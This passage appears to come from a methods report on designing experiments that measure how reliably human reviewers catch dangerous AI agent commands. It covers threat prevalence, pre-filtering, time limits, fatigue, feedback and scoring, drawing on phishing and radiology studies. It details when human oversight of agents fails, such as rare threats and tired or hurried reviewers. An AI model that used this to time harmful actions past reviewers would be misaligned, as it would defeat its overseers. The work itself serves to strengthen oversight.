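The term in brackets is the distance between x and the midpoint of the curves. At the cut-off, that distance is c and L(x) equals β, so

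c = ln β / d′

The detection rate is then Φ(d′/2 − c) and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−d′/2 − c). Φ is the inverse of z and gives the share of the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a point (NORMSDIST in Excel).

The following table applies these formulas to an overseer with a d′ of 2 when both errors are equally bad. The last column assumes that the overseer moves the criterion only half the distance that the formula gives.

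| Prevalence | Best c | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Detection rate with half the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 34% | 0.33 | 75% | 9% | 80% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% | 67% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 3.45 | 0.7% | 0.0004% | 23% |

When 1% of items are threats and both kinds of error count equally, the best available policy misses nine threats in ten because it avoids far more false alarms. Among 10,000 items, 100 are threats. An overseer who keeps c at 0 misses 16 of them and wrongly stops about 1,570 benign items, for a total of nearly 1,600 errors. Raising c to 2.30 increases the misses to about 90 but reduces the wrongly stopped items to about five, for a total of 95 errors. Approving everything would produce 100 errors, so even with the best policy this overseer adds very little.

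People seem to shift their criterion in the direction the formula gives, but not as far. In Fleck and Mitroff's group without the key, lowering prevalence from 50% to 10% raised c by about 0.40, two-thirds of the ideal 0.59 for a d′ of 3.7. Lowering it from 50% to 2% raised c by 0.78, three-quarters of the ideal 1.04. The table's last column is therefore, if anything, a little optimistic. Even so, detection in that column falls by 40 percentage points between 50% and 1% prevalence, with no loss of skill.

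Misses and false alarms rarely do equal harm. Refusing a harmless command wastes a minute, while approving the wrong one can wipe a disk. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the cost term is ln(1/99), which exactly cancels the ln 99 from 1% prevalence. The best c is then 0, and the overseer should still stop 84% of threats, though this also means stopping 16% of benign items.

More misses therefore don't necessarily mean that overseers are careless. The overseer who stops 44% of threats at 1% prevalence is behaving optimally if a miss is about ten times as bad as a false alarm, but is not nearly cautious enough if it is a thousand times as bad. To judge an experiment, readers need to know how much reason participants had to avoid each kind of error. If threats are rare and a game deducts the same number of points for either error, players who miss most of the threats may be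 playing well.

The formula also assumes that overseers know the prevalence. In practice, they have to infer it from what they have seen or been told, and their estimates may be badly wrong, particularly at the start of a session.

### Which prevalence to copy

A realistic experiment should use the share of threats found among the items a human overseer has to judge in practice. This can be very different from the share among all the agent's actions, because a program often sorts the actions first.

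A filter can make threats much more common or much rarer for the overseer, depending on whether the overseer reviews the actions it flags or the ones it lets through. Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is a threat, and that the filter flags 90% of threats and 5% of benign actions. Out of 100,000 actions, it flags 90 threats and 4,995 benign ones. If the overseer reviews the flagged actions, about 1.8% of them are threats, nearly 18 times the original share. If the filter blocks the flagged actions and the overseer reviews the rest, only 10 of the remaining 94,915 actions are threats, or about 0.01%.

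Sawyer and Hancock's "prevalence paradox" concerns the second arrangement. As automation removes more attacks, people become more likely to miss those that remain. The table below shows how large the difference could be for an overseer with a d′ of 2 who shifts their criterion half as far as would be ideal if misses and false alarms were equally bad. The table also includes a more cautious filter that flags 99% of threats and 30% of benign actions.

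| What the overseer reviews | Items | Threats | Prevalence | Detection rate | Threats the overseer stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 23% | 23 |
| Actions flagged by the cautious filter | 30,069 | 99 | 0.33% | 33% | 33 |
| Actions flagged by the original filter | 5,085 | 90 | 1.8% | 50% | 45 |
| Actions left after the original filter has blocked 90 threats | 94,915 | 10 | 0.01% | 10% | 1 |

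The cautious filter lets only one threat bypass the overseer, compared with ten for the original filter, yet the overseer stops fewer threats. In this calculation, the cautious filter flags nine more threats, but it also flags so many extra benign items that threats become rarer among the items the overseer reviews, and the overseer misses more than nine additional threats as a result.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reached a similar conclusion using a simulation. The simulated program gives each of a coding agent's actions a risk score and refers those above a threshold to a reviewer, who judges a certain number reliably and then tires. With a capacity of 25 reviews, referring every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while referring 64% of actions let 42% through. Prevalence did not affect the simulated reviewer. Real reviewers might be affected by both fatigue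 and prevalence, which would strengthen the case against referring everything. But the result follows from the assumptions about the reviewer and involved no human participants. Turan also deliberately chose difficult cases, so two-thirds of the 125 test actions counted as dangerous, and the set would be a poor guide to prevalence in a real queue.

My table's counterpart in real life is unlikely to be so tidy, because the table holds d′ at 2 throughout.

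A filter that clears obviously harmless actions leaves the overseer with benign actions that resemble threats, which lowers d′. The threats that get past a blocking filter are also likely to look innocent. An experimenter should therefore run the real filter on real actions and show participants the ones that remain, rather than use easy items and match only the share of threats.

Yan's experiment with the simulated assistant suggests that raising the share of threats in a queue may not improve detection much. Letting a model automatically allow some of the necessary actions raised the share of overreach among the remaining decisions from 39% to 70%, yet participants blocked no more of the overreach than those who judged every action.

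The frequency of each type of threat also affects detection, as Wolfe and colleagues showed with mixed targets. If 1.8% of the items in a queue are threats and a tenth of those are credential theft, the overseer sees credential theft about once in 560 items. A test with the same overall prevalence, but with credential theft as its only threat, would probably overstate how well people catch it.

### One prevalence or several

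Testing only at the queue's own prevalence gives the most direct answer, but it requires a very large number of decisions when threats are rare. Testing only at 50% yields many threats per hour and a good estimate of d′, but the measured detection rate will usually be higher than in a job where threats are rare. Testing at several levels shows how quickly detection falls as threats become rarer.

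Each prevalence level should be a fixed fraction of the one before, for example 50%, 10% and 2%. In the 2005 experiment, misses rose by 9 percentage points when prevalence fell fivefold from 50% to 10%, and by 14 points when it fell tenfold from 10% to 1%. Both results work out to 13 or 14 points per tenfold drop, which roughly fits a logarithmic curve. Miss rates at 50%, 40% and 30% would therefore barely differ.

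How to extend such a curve to lower prevalences is less certain. Caruso and colleagues found a roughly straight-line relation between the criterion shift and the gap in percentage points. If that line held at very low prevalence, going from 2% to 0.1% would hardly matter, because the gap from 50% would widen by only 1.9 points. The logarithmic curve, like the formula for the best criterion, implies a substantial further loss. The Airport Scanner data support the logarithmic curve, and no other source here has much data in that range. But extending the 2005 results by another factor of ten gives a miss rate of about 44% at 0.1%, and Airport Scanner's players missed 73% of their rarest items. The tasks were different, but so large a discrepancy is a good reason to label any figure below the lowest tested prevalence as an extrapolation.

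Changing the prevalence also changes the number of threats each participant sees, the length of the session, or both. If every participant judges 300 items, as in Sawyer and Hancock's study, those at 20% prevalence see 60 threats and those at 1% see three, so the first group gets far more practice. If the experimenter keeps the number of threats the same, the low-prevalence session becomes much longer and people may tire. Fleck and Mitroff's 2% block had 1,000 trials, compared with 200 at 50%. Experimenters can partly correct for these differences by training everyone on the same threats beforehand and comparing performance at the same point in the session.

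The experimenter must also decide whether each person should work at one prevalence level or at all of them. Testing the same people at every level removes differences between individuals from the comparison, but habits can carry over from one level to the next. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short burst of frequent targets with feedback made people more willing to object in the low-prevalence block that followed. Fleck and Mitroff, who gave no feedback, ran half their participants from high to low prevalence and half in reverse, and found no systematic effect of order. Reversing the order for half the participants takes little effort and shows whether order affects the results. If it does, using a separate group for each level is safer.

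When even a large study would contain too few rare threats, the two kinds of test can complement each other. Benign items are plentiful at low prevalence, so the false-alarm rate there is easy to measure. Combining it with the d′ from a high-prevalence test gives a predicted detection rate:

H = Φ[d′ + z(F)]

With a d′ of 2 and a false-alarm rate of 1.6%, the formula predicts a detection rate of about 44%. This will be too high if people skip some of the items when threats are rare, because d′ then falls. The formula also assumes that the two curves have the same width. A few real threats in the low-prevalence test are enough to reveal a large error. For example, if people catch 2 of 40 threats when the formula predicts 44%, the d′ from the high-prevalence test does not apply.

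## Choosing the time per decision and the length of the session

People who rarely find a threat tend to stop looking sooner, so prevalence partly determines how long they spend on each item. The experimenter still has to set the time limit for each decision and the length of the session. There is little research on how these choices combine with prevalence. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes expectations about prevalence as underexplored in stressful tasks that require both speed and accuracy. The null result on time limits in Caruso and colleagues' pooled experiments adds little evidence on this question.

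### Four kinds of time pressure

A deadline for each item affects only the overseers who would have taken longer, who must now judge an item they have only partly read. The experimenter also has to choose how to count items left unanswered when time runs out, and this choice changes the measured rates even if the overseer's behaviour stays the same. Suppose an overseer stops 80% of the threats and 10% of the benign items they answer, and runs out of time on a random tenth of each. If unanswered items count as approved, the rates become 72% and 9%. If they count as refused, the rates become 82% and 19%. If they are left out, the rates stay at 80% and 10%.

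A time limit on the whole session, like the browser game's 60 seconds, lets people choose how long to spend on each item. Time spent on one item leaves less for the others, so they may do best by reading less than they could.

Rewarding throughput, for example by paying reviewers per item, gives them a reason to read quickly without setting a time limit. It can also shift their criterion for refusing a command. If refusing means writing an explanation or waiting for the agent to try something else, it takes longer than approving, so reviewers have a reason to approve doubtful commands. If both answers take equally long, the reward should mainly shorten reading time.

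Competing work draws attention away from the items even when people have plenty of time. Anthropic's testers, for example, were busy with a coding task but apparently not rushed. *Why our brains miss red flags about phishing* (Lawson, 2025) describes research by Milena Head's team at McMaster University, which found that multitasking makes people worse at detecting phishing and that simple cues can help considerably. A busy person may approve some items without reading them, which lowers d′ and raises c. Response times can hide this, because a prompt that stays open for 40 seconds while someone finishes a line of code may be read for only one second.

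An email that threatens to close an account within 24 hours may hurry the reader, but that urgency is a property of the threat, so it belongs with the choice of items rather than the time allowed per decision.

### What extra seconds are worth

People usually judge better when they take longer, up to a point. Psychologists call this the speed–accuracy trade-off and often describe it with a curve that rises quickly and then levels off:

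d′(t) = λ(1 − e^(−(t − δ)/τ)) for t greater than δ, and 0 before that

Here t is the time spent on the item, in seconds. The delay δ is the time before the person has learned anything useful. The limit λ is the d′ the person would reach with unlimited time. The time constant τ is the number of seconds it takes for the remaining gap between d′ and λ to shrink to about 37% of its previous size. The constant e is about 2.718.

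In an invented example with λ = 3, τ = 2 seconds and δ = 0.5 seconds, d′ is 3 × (1 − e^(−0.75)), or about 1.6, after two seconds and 3 × (1 − e^(−2.75)), or about 2.8, after six. With a neutral criterion (c = 0), the detection rate is Φ(d′/2), which is 79% after two seconds and 92% after six. The last column of the table shows the same person at 10% prevalence, again assuming that overseers move their criterion half as far as would be ideal if misses and false alarms were equally bad.

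| Seconds spent | d′ | Detection rate, neutral criterion | Detection rate at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 63% | 9% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 79% | 54% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 89% | 79% |
| 6 | 2.8 | 92% | 84% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 93% | 87% |

Increasing the time per decision from two seconds to six raises the detection rate by 13 percentage points with a neutral criterion, but by about 30 at 10% prevalence. When threats are rare, an item has to look very suspicious before it is worth stopping, and few items look that suspicious after a brief look. A pilot study in which half the items are threats can therefore greatly underestimate how much a tight deadline would reduce detection in a queue with few threats.

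A session clock encourages haste, as we can see with the same invented numbers. Suppose half the items are threats, each right answer earns a point, each wrong one loses a point, and the next item takes a second to appear. In a minute, a player who spends two seconds on each item judges 20 of them and scores about 11 points. A player who spends six seconds judges eight or nine and scores about 7. If every error also freezes the game for two seconds, the faster player still leads, by about 10 points to 7. The best strategy in this game misses 21% of threats, although the same player could reduce that to 8% by reading for longer.

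Researchers estimate the curve for real items by interrupting people with a signal at one of several chosen times, requiring an answer within a fraction of a second, and calculating d′ for each signal time. In a study of commands, the experimenter could hide the text after one, two, four or eight seconds, chosen at random, and ask for an immediate decision. Sorting ordinary answers by response time is not a substitute, because people spend longer on difficult items, so their slow answers may well be less accurate than their quick ones.

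### When people do not use the time

In the formula, t is the time a person spends looking, which may be much less than the time allowed. If someone always stops after two seconds, extending the deadline from six seconds to twenty leaves their d′ at 1.6. Yan's participants, who had no stated time limit, took only about eight seconds per decision.

When threats are rare, people stop searching sooner and are more reluctant to object. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage-screening research, reports that people look at fewer objects in each image as prevalence falls. A longer deadline can only help with stopping too soon, and only for people who wanted to keep searching.

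One remedy is to make people wait before they can answer. Rich, Kunar and colleagues (2008) tried this with simple displays in *Why do we miss rare targets?* A minimum delay removed the prevalence effect when the target differed from everything around it in one basic feature, but not when it differed only in how its parts were arranged, like a T among Ls. In the easier, single-feature search, the misses seemed to be slips in answering, like those that Fleck and Mitroff's participants corrected by pressing a key. In the harder search, people seemed to have stopped looking before they found the target, and the delay did not make them resume.

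*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes tests in which forced slowing also failed. Greying out the approve button for three seconds may therefore prevent reflexive clicks without getting anyone to read the end of a long command. An experimenter could test this by comparing the delay with an equally long task that requires reading, such as marking the part of the command most likely to cause harm.

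People may also look at an item while thinking about something else. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports on 60 people searching at either 10% or 50% prevalence, and attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If the same is true of commands, extra seconds will help little, because people's attention can wander during those seconds too.

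Early quitting may also depend on whether people are told about their errors. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) found that rare targets led to shorter searches and more misses when participants received feedback, but had no reliable effect without it. An experimenter who changes the time limit and the feedback together will not know which one changed the result.

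The quitting account may not apply to every kind of monitoring. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects it for searches of moving displays. Watching an agent's actions scroll past may be more like searching a moving display than judging one prompt at a time is.

### Viewing time in phishing experiments

*The Relationship Between Social Persuasion Strategies, Phishing Features and Email Exposure Time* (Tanvir, 2020), an honours thesis at the University of Adelaide, varied viewing time directly. The 136 participants imagined being a professor's assistant and sorted 60 emails, 20 of them phishing, into ten categories such as "Urgent", "Banking" and "Phishing". Nobody told them the study was about phishing. They saw each email for either 7 or 15 seconds, at random, with a countdown above it, and then chose a category on a new page.

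Tanvir measured performance as the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. It averaged 0.10 with 7 seconds and 0.21 with 15 seconds, a statistically significant difference (F(1, 134) = 15.09, p < 0.001). The extra time helped about equally whatever persuasion technique the email used. Tanvir had expected familiar techniques, such as invoking authority or urgency, to have a bigger advantage under the shorter limit, but found no evidence of this (p = 0.57).

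This score can double without people getting better at telling phishing from genuine email. Someone who flags 12% of phishing emails and 1.5% of genuine ones scores about 0.10, and someone who flags 26% and 5% scores 0.21, yet both have a d′ of about 1. Rates this low are plausible here, because participants caught only 15% of phishing emails with one suspicious feature and 40% of those with three. The longer viewing time may have improved discrimination, made people more willing to choose "Phishing", or both. Separate hit and false-alarm rates for the two groups would help show which.

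Neither group had time to read the longest emails in full. The emails were up to 100 words long, and at an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, people read about 28 words in 7 seconds and 60 in 15. Tanvir put the spelling and grammar mistakes in the first two lines so that the 7-second group could see them. This was fair to participants, but the experiment probably understates the harm of short viewing times when the warning sign comes at the end of a message.

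The experiment also fixed the viewing time, so the 15-second group could not move on early. The result is therefore evidence about longer viewing, and a deadline that people are free to ignore might have had a smaller effect. The thesis excluded 58 people who did not finish, and the longer version took an average of 45 minutes, compared with 30 for the shorter one. If less patient people were more likely to abandon the longer version, those who remained would have done better anyway. Tanvir's supervisors, Auton and Sturman, have since published *Persuasion under pressure* (2025), a journal article on time constraints and persuasion in phishing.

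Where people look may matter as much as how long they have. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), participants who looked at the sender's details were less likely to fall for phishing. In 94 cases, people were fooled because they trusted the sender, and they had spent more than two seconds reading the sender's details in only 10 of these. This is only a correlation, and people who already trust a sender have little reason to study the address. When participants reviewed the phishing emails afterwards, they could point to something suspicious in nearly all of them. Most therefore knew what to look for, although searching an email known to be fake is much easier than noticing something odd in an ordinary inbox.

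### What happens over a long session

The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection during a monitoring session. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, trace the finding to Second World War radar operators, whose detection fell within a 30-minute session. They note that the decline is steeper when items arrive quickly, the task relies heavily on memory and the signals are hard to notice. Reviewing a long run of agent commands can have all three features, especially if recognising a threat depends on something the agent did twenty steps earlier.

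The same researchers reanalysed six radiology studies, combining two because their methods were similar. All the readers had relevant experience, and the test sets contained far more abnormal cases than ordinary screening does. The table gives the estimated change from the start of a session to the end, with the two rates in percentage points. The false-alarm figures come from the reported share of normal cases that readers passed correctly.

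| Cases in one session | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 mammograms | +15 | −8 | −16% |
| 50 mammograms | −7 (not significant) | −7 (not significant) | −23% |
| 60 bone X-rays | −1 (not significant) | −27 | −18% |
| 100 chest X-rays | −8 | −5 (not significant) | Not available |
| 100 chest CT scans | −41 | −3 (not significant) | −9% |

Readers sped up in every dataset that recorded time, but detection did not always get worse. In the sessions of 27 mammograms, both rates improved, probably because readers were still getting used to the task. This warm-up can cancel out an early decline, so participants need practice before the measured items begin.

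In the CT study, radiologists and trainees looked for small nodules in 100 sets of images that scrolled at a fixed speed, so the session was long and the time for each case was limited. Among scans that contained nodules, the share that readers rated as certainly abnormal fell from 61% in the first 25 cases to 32% in the last 25, while the share that they gave the lowest possible score rose from 10% to 41%. Many readers had apparently stopped noticing the nodules, since a slight increase in caution would probably have moved more scores to the middle of the scale.

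Eye-tracking in the 50-mammogram sessions showed that readers' eyes reached the abnormality as quickly at the end as at the beginning, but rested on each suspicious location for 0.6 seconds less on average. That is a large drop, because the typical time on an abnormality was 1.8 seconds when readers reported it and 1.6 seconds when they looked at it but did not report it.

None of these studies was designed to measure change over time. In the bone study, everyone saw 30 easier cases followed by 30 harder ones. The researchers adjusted for this, but because difficulty was so closely tied to position, the result depends heavily on that adjustment. They also chose the studies because they had the raw data, and did not correct for multiple comparisons. The 41-point fall is too large to dismiss on those grounds, but it comes from one unusually demanding task.

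Performance may decline much less in ordinary screening. Taylor-Phillips's group later ran a randomised trial covering about 1.2 million women in the English breast screening programme, published in *JAMA* in 2016. Two people read each mammogram, and the second reader went through the batch in either the same order as the first or the reverse. Reversing the order meant that the two readers finished on different cases, so it should have caught more cancers if readers got much worse towards the end. Cancer was detected in 0.88% of women when the orders differed and 0.87% when they matched, which was not a significant difference. Batches were typically about 35 cases, so the trial is weak evidence about someone who judges hundreds of items without a break.

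An experiment should therefore last at least as long as an uninterrupted stretch of the real job, because a one-minute game cannot show how people perform in their second hour of work. If the experiment is shorter, researchers should report how long people had been working alongside the detection rate.

### Why detection falls over a session

If participants catch fewer threats late in a session than early on, fatigue is the natural explanation, but they may also have learned that threats are rare, or be hurrying because time is running out. The late threats may also be harder, or different people may be judging them.

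A change in who is still judging items can make the detection rate fall steeply even if no participant's performance changes. In an invented example, 500 careful participants each stop 30% of threats and 500 hasty ones each stop 4%, so the detection rate is 17% on the early items, which both groups judge. If only the hasty participants get past item 50 before the session ends, the rate on later items is 4%. The fall in Anthropic's study is similar, but the published figures do not show whether it has the same cause.

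Placing each threat at a random point in each participant's sequence makes the early and late threats equally hard on average. If each person sees only one threat, chance should decide whether it appears at, say, item 5 or item 50. Tanvir showed everyone the emails in the same order, so a fall in detection over the session might have reflected harder emails near the end.

Placing threats at random positions does not stop people from leaving before their threat appears. The simplest solution is to give everyone the same number of items and no overall time limit. If people must be free to stop, the experimenter can compare early and late threats among those who reached the last position, and report how many did not. This comparison works best if meeting a threat does not affect who continues. For example, if refusing a dangerous command ends the task early, people who approved it will be overrepresented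 among those who reach the end.

Fatigue is harder to separate from the effect of learning that targets are rare, because both grow as people work through benign items. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a baggage-search experiment in which misses rose during the session at 2% prevalence but not at high prevalence. Learning that targets are rare could explain this, but they point out that theories of vigilance also predict a larger decline in detection when targets are rare.

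*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* separates the effect of rarity from general tiredness by using two types of target in the same session, one defined by colour and the other by orientation. The researchers changed which type was more common while keeping the total number of targets constant. People missed more of whichever type was rarer, with no change in false alarms. Tiredness should have affected both types, so it cannot explain the difference. An oversight study could do the same with destructive commands and data leaks, making each the rarer type for half the participants.

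Other causes call for other comparisons.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Give a random half of participants a rest midway | Detection recovers after the rest |
| Learned rarity | Let a random half practise at the session's prevalence first | Their detection starts lower and falls less |
| A clock running out | Give a random half a longer session, and compare both halves at the same item | Those with less time left answer faster and miss more |
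| Different people reaching late items | Follow only those who finish | The fall shrinks or disappears |

These tests are imperfect because a rest may also break the habit of approving everything, and long practice can tire people before the session starts. Calculating d′ and c separately for the early, middle and late parts of the session also helps, with data pooled across participants if each saw few threats.

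### Settings to choose and record

Experimenters can set deadlines using response times from a pilot without time limits. A limit at the 25th percentile would cut short three-quarters of the pilot decisions, while one at the 95th would cut short very few. If two groups with different deadlines have similar response times, the experiment has barely varied reading time, so equal detection rates would not show that time is unimportant.

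| Setting | Choice | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Time per item | No limit, or limits based on pilot times | The limit, and the share of threats and benign items that reached it |
| Unanswered items | Whatever the real system does with them | Both error rates, with and without these items |
| Minimum wait | None, unless the study is testing one | Time from the moment the buttons unlock to the answer |
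| Session length | The same number of items for everyone | Items completed, minutes elapsed, breaks and dropouts |
| Visible clock or progress bar | As in the real job | What participants could see |
| Position of threats | Random for each participant | Item number, minutes elapsed and items since the last threat |
| Other work | The task the overseer would really be doing | When the prompt appeared, when the person turned to it and when they answered |

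Response times are most useful when reported separately for hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes. They should be given as medians with some measure of spread, because a few long pauses can pull an average far above most people's times. Very fast misses suggest that people did not read the item, while misses as slow as hits suggest that they read it and judged it safe. The experimenter should also record whether participants scrolled to the end of a long command or opened the log, since time on screen does not show what they looked at.

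## Choosing what participants are told, asked and rewarded for

Asking participants to look for threats rather than to complete a coding task can greatly change the measured detection rate, even when similar people see the same commands equally often and for the same length of time. Feedback, scoring and even the labels on the answer buttons can have similar effects. These choices can change either how carefully people look or how readily they object.

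### Announcing the threats

In *Phishing for the Truth*, Parsons, McCormac and colleagues (2013) had 117 people role-play managing 50 emails. Only half were told that the study was about recognising phishing. The informed half handled the phishing emails significantly better and took longer to decide. They were better at telling phishing from genuine email, not just more willing to call an email phishing, so knowing the study's purpose raised d′.

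The instruction to spot phishing presumably taught participants nothing about it. More likely, it led them to examine emails they would otherwise have skimmed, since approving some items unread lowers d′ as well as the detection rate. An experiment that tells participants to spot the threat therefore measures what they can catch when they are looking, while one that leaves the threat unannounced measures how often they look without a reminder.

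If people miss a threat even when looking for it, they need training or a clearer display. If they catch it only when told to look, training may do little, and the designer should change the number of prompts or how those prompts interrupt.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers to review a code change that contained two security flaws. One group received only general instructions, such as to take the review seriously. Another was also told that the researchers were interested in security issues, and those developers were eight times as likely to detect the flaws. Two further groups were told this and given a security checklist, but the checklist did not significantly improve detection, even when it was tailored to the flaws in that code. The effect of mentioning security is hard to dismiss, but with 150 developers split among four groups, the study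 could have missed a modest benefit from the checklists.

Braz and colleagues also describe earlier work by Naiakshina and colleagues, in which 40 computer science students wrote code for storing passwords. None of the 20 whose task description left out security stored the passwords securely, while 12 of the 20 who were explicitly asked for a secure solution achieved some level of security. If the groups were similar, at most eight students in the first group did not know how, though that group's results alone might suggest that none of them knew.

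A milder approach is to tell participants that errors are possible without asking them to look for any. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports an experiment in which people classified samples with an AI's advice. Of those who had read a warning about AI errors, 93% said afterwards that they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of the others. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly (24.4% and 20.5%). These results rely on recollection, and a warning may make people more willing to say they noticed errors. The experimenter therefore still has to count the errors that participants rejected.

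One study can measure both habit and ability. *Revealing the Hidden Effects of Phishing Emails* (Abdrabou, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) had 39 people play an assistant sorting an absent boss's 36 emails, nine of them phishing, into folders for important, normal, spam and unwanted mail. They then went through the same emails again, classifying each as phishing or not. An oversight study could do the same by having people approve commands during a coding task, then judge those commands again once they know the study's purpose.

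In the second pass, people get another look as well as a warning, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity. A separate group that starts with the announced task would show how much familiarity contributes. The first pass also needs an answer that clearly counts as stopping the threat, because someone who bins a phishing email may have recognised it or may have taken it for an advertisement.

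### Telling people whether they were right

Feedback after each decision shows participants how common threats are, as well as how well they are performing. Someone who has seen "correct" after 98 of 100 approvals knows that threats are rare and has reason to demand more evidence before objecting. Without feedback, someone who has approved a long run of items may not know whether there were few threats or they have been missing them.

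Participants can then estimate prevalence only from their own alarms, which are a poor guide. At 2% prevalence, an overseer who stops 80% of threats and 10% of benign items will stop about 11% of all items. If the overseer assumes that most of these alarms were justified, threats will seem nearly six times as common as they are. The best criterion for that mistaken prevalence is only about half as far from neutral as the best one for the true prevalence.

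When people judge items one at a time and the categories shade into one another, a lack of feedback can reverse the low-prevalence effect, not just weaken it. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues (2018) in which people without feedback broadened a category as examples of it became rarer. Levari and colleagues called this *prevalence-induced concept change*. In command approval, an overseer who no longer sees any commands that delete home directories might start to treat an untidy but harmless script as dangerous. Lyu and colleagues later confirmed that people included more in the rare category without feedback and less with it.

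Later experiments used tasks closer to real screening. The results below are from Caruso and colleagues, except the last row, which is from Cox.

| Task | Rare targets, with feedback | Rare targets, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Finding blast cells (immature blood cells) | More reluctant to report, among novices and experts | No significant shift |
| Spotting road hazards | More misses | No low-prevalence effect, but no clear broadening either |
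| Matching unfamiliar faces | More missed mismatches | No low-prevalence effect |
| Classifying skin lesions | More reluctant to report | A weak broadening of the category |
| Finding a T among Ls | More misses | No reliable change in misses, more false alarms |

Cox compared prevalences of 80% and 20%, so even the rarer targets were far more common than most real threats. Cox also compared feedback with no feedback across two separate experiments, one with 106 people who received feedback and one with 98 who did not.

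Overseers who get no feedback can still show the low-prevalence effect. Fleck and Mitroff's participants received none, and radiologists seldom learn promptly about a cancer they overlooked, yet both groups missed more targets when targets were rare. Perhaps they could tell without feedback that targets were rare, because a target like a hammer is unmistakable once seen and radiologists know how few patients have cancer.

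An experiment should give participants the same feedback they would get in the real job, including any bias in it. Someone who refuses a harmless command finds out quickly, because the agent stalls or asks again, but someone who approves a data leak may never find out. This feedback exposes false alarms and hides misses, which probably pushes people towards approving. Telling participants whether each decision was right removes this bias and also teaches them how common threats are faster than the job would.

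Practice items can also affect how common participants think threats are. Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, describes how Wolfe and colleagues showed people a burst of 40 pictures with frequent targets and feedback before each run of 200 pictures without feedback. These bursts seem to have left people with the impression that targets were common. Practice sessions can create the same impression by accident, since they often contain many threats and correct every mistake. Designers can avoid this by matching the prevalence in practice to that of the session or, as Miyazaki did, by stating the prevalence before each block.

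### False feedback and appeals to importance

If people object more readily when they think they are missing threats, an experimenter can make them do so by telling them they are missing some. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports five experiments with 20 people in each condition. In most of the experiments, people without medical training had a short training session and then searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer.

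In the first experiment, some participants read invented feedback after each block saying that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%. They missed fewer cancers than a group with no feedback but raised more false alarms, and d′ did not change significantly. They also took longer to declare an image clear, so they may have searched more thoroughly as well as being more willing to report cancer. Participants who read that they were doing slightly better than average performed like the group with no feedback.

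The people who had read that they were doing badly missed the fewest cancers, but afterwards they gave the lowest ratings of their own effort and motivation. A questionnaire about effort is therefore a poor way to check whether a framing worked.

The researchers then tried to reduce both errors at once by telling participants that they were missing too many cancers and raising too many false alarms. False alarms rose anyway, and misses did not clearly fall in the small sample.

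Honest appeals had mixed results. People who signed a pledge to search as well as they could missed fewer targets when searching for a T among Ls, and had a higher d′. The same pledge made no detectable difference with mammograms, possibly because people already took cancer seriously. But those who signed had also read a statement comparing the task to finding cancers and weapons, while the others had read nothing, so the signature itself may not have mattered.

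In the last experiment, everyone read a passage about breast screening. One version was factual, and the other emphasised the harm of wrong diagnoses and said the research might help save lives. Readers of the second version missed fewer cancers, with no significant difference in false alarms. Describing what is at stake can therefore change the detection rate, and a study that describes an agent's workspace as a disposable test folder will probably get different results from one that describes it as a hospital's records. The description should match what the real overseer believes.

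### Asking a different question

Reviewers answering an approval prompt decide whether an item may pass, and when threats are rare the answer is nearly always yes. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* tested a different task, "similarity search", in three experiments with 41, 40 and 44 adults. Participants had to pick out the object most similar to the target in every display, whether or not the display contained a target. The researchers could not detect a low-prevalence effect with this task, although the same displays produced a strong one when participants reported whether a target was present.

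The new question probably works because it has no "nothing here" answer, so people cannot stop early by saying no and do not have to decide how much evidence is enough. It greatly reduced the effect without any training, although the experiments were too small to rule out that a modest effect remains.

An approval screen could use the same idea by having a reviewer pick which of the agent's last ten commands would do the most harm if it were a mistake. Someone would still have to decide whether to stop that command, and the decision would still depend on that person's criterion. But reviewers would be more likely to examine a dangerous command carefully. Grouping commands delays the agent, so the method suits actions that can wait.

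Experimenters can use comparisons to measure skill with little influence from the criterion. Show people two commands, tell them that exactly one is a threat, and ask which. Under the equal-width model, the difference in suspiciousness between the two has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so

share of pairs judged correctly = Φ(d′ / √2)

When shown pairs of commands in which one is dangerous, a person with a d′ of 2 picks the right command 92% of the time. Researchers should never report this score as a detection rate, because no real overseer knows in advance that one of two commands is dangerous.

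### Points, penalties and delays

Scoring tells participants how much each error matters. The earlier formula for the best criterion used only the costs of errors. With rewards for right answers as well, what matters is the gap between the points for a right answer and a wrong one:

β = [(1 − p) / p] × (gap for benign items / gap for threats)

Consider an invented game with a prevalence of 34%.

| | Stops it | Approves it |
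|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | +100 | −100 |
| **Benign command** | −30 | +10 |

The gap is 40 points for benign commands and 200 for threats. For a player with a d′ of 2, the best c is −0.47, which gives a detection rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. If the two gaps were equal, the best c for the same player would give rates of 75% and 9%, so the unequal scoring alone raises the detection rate by 18 percentage points.

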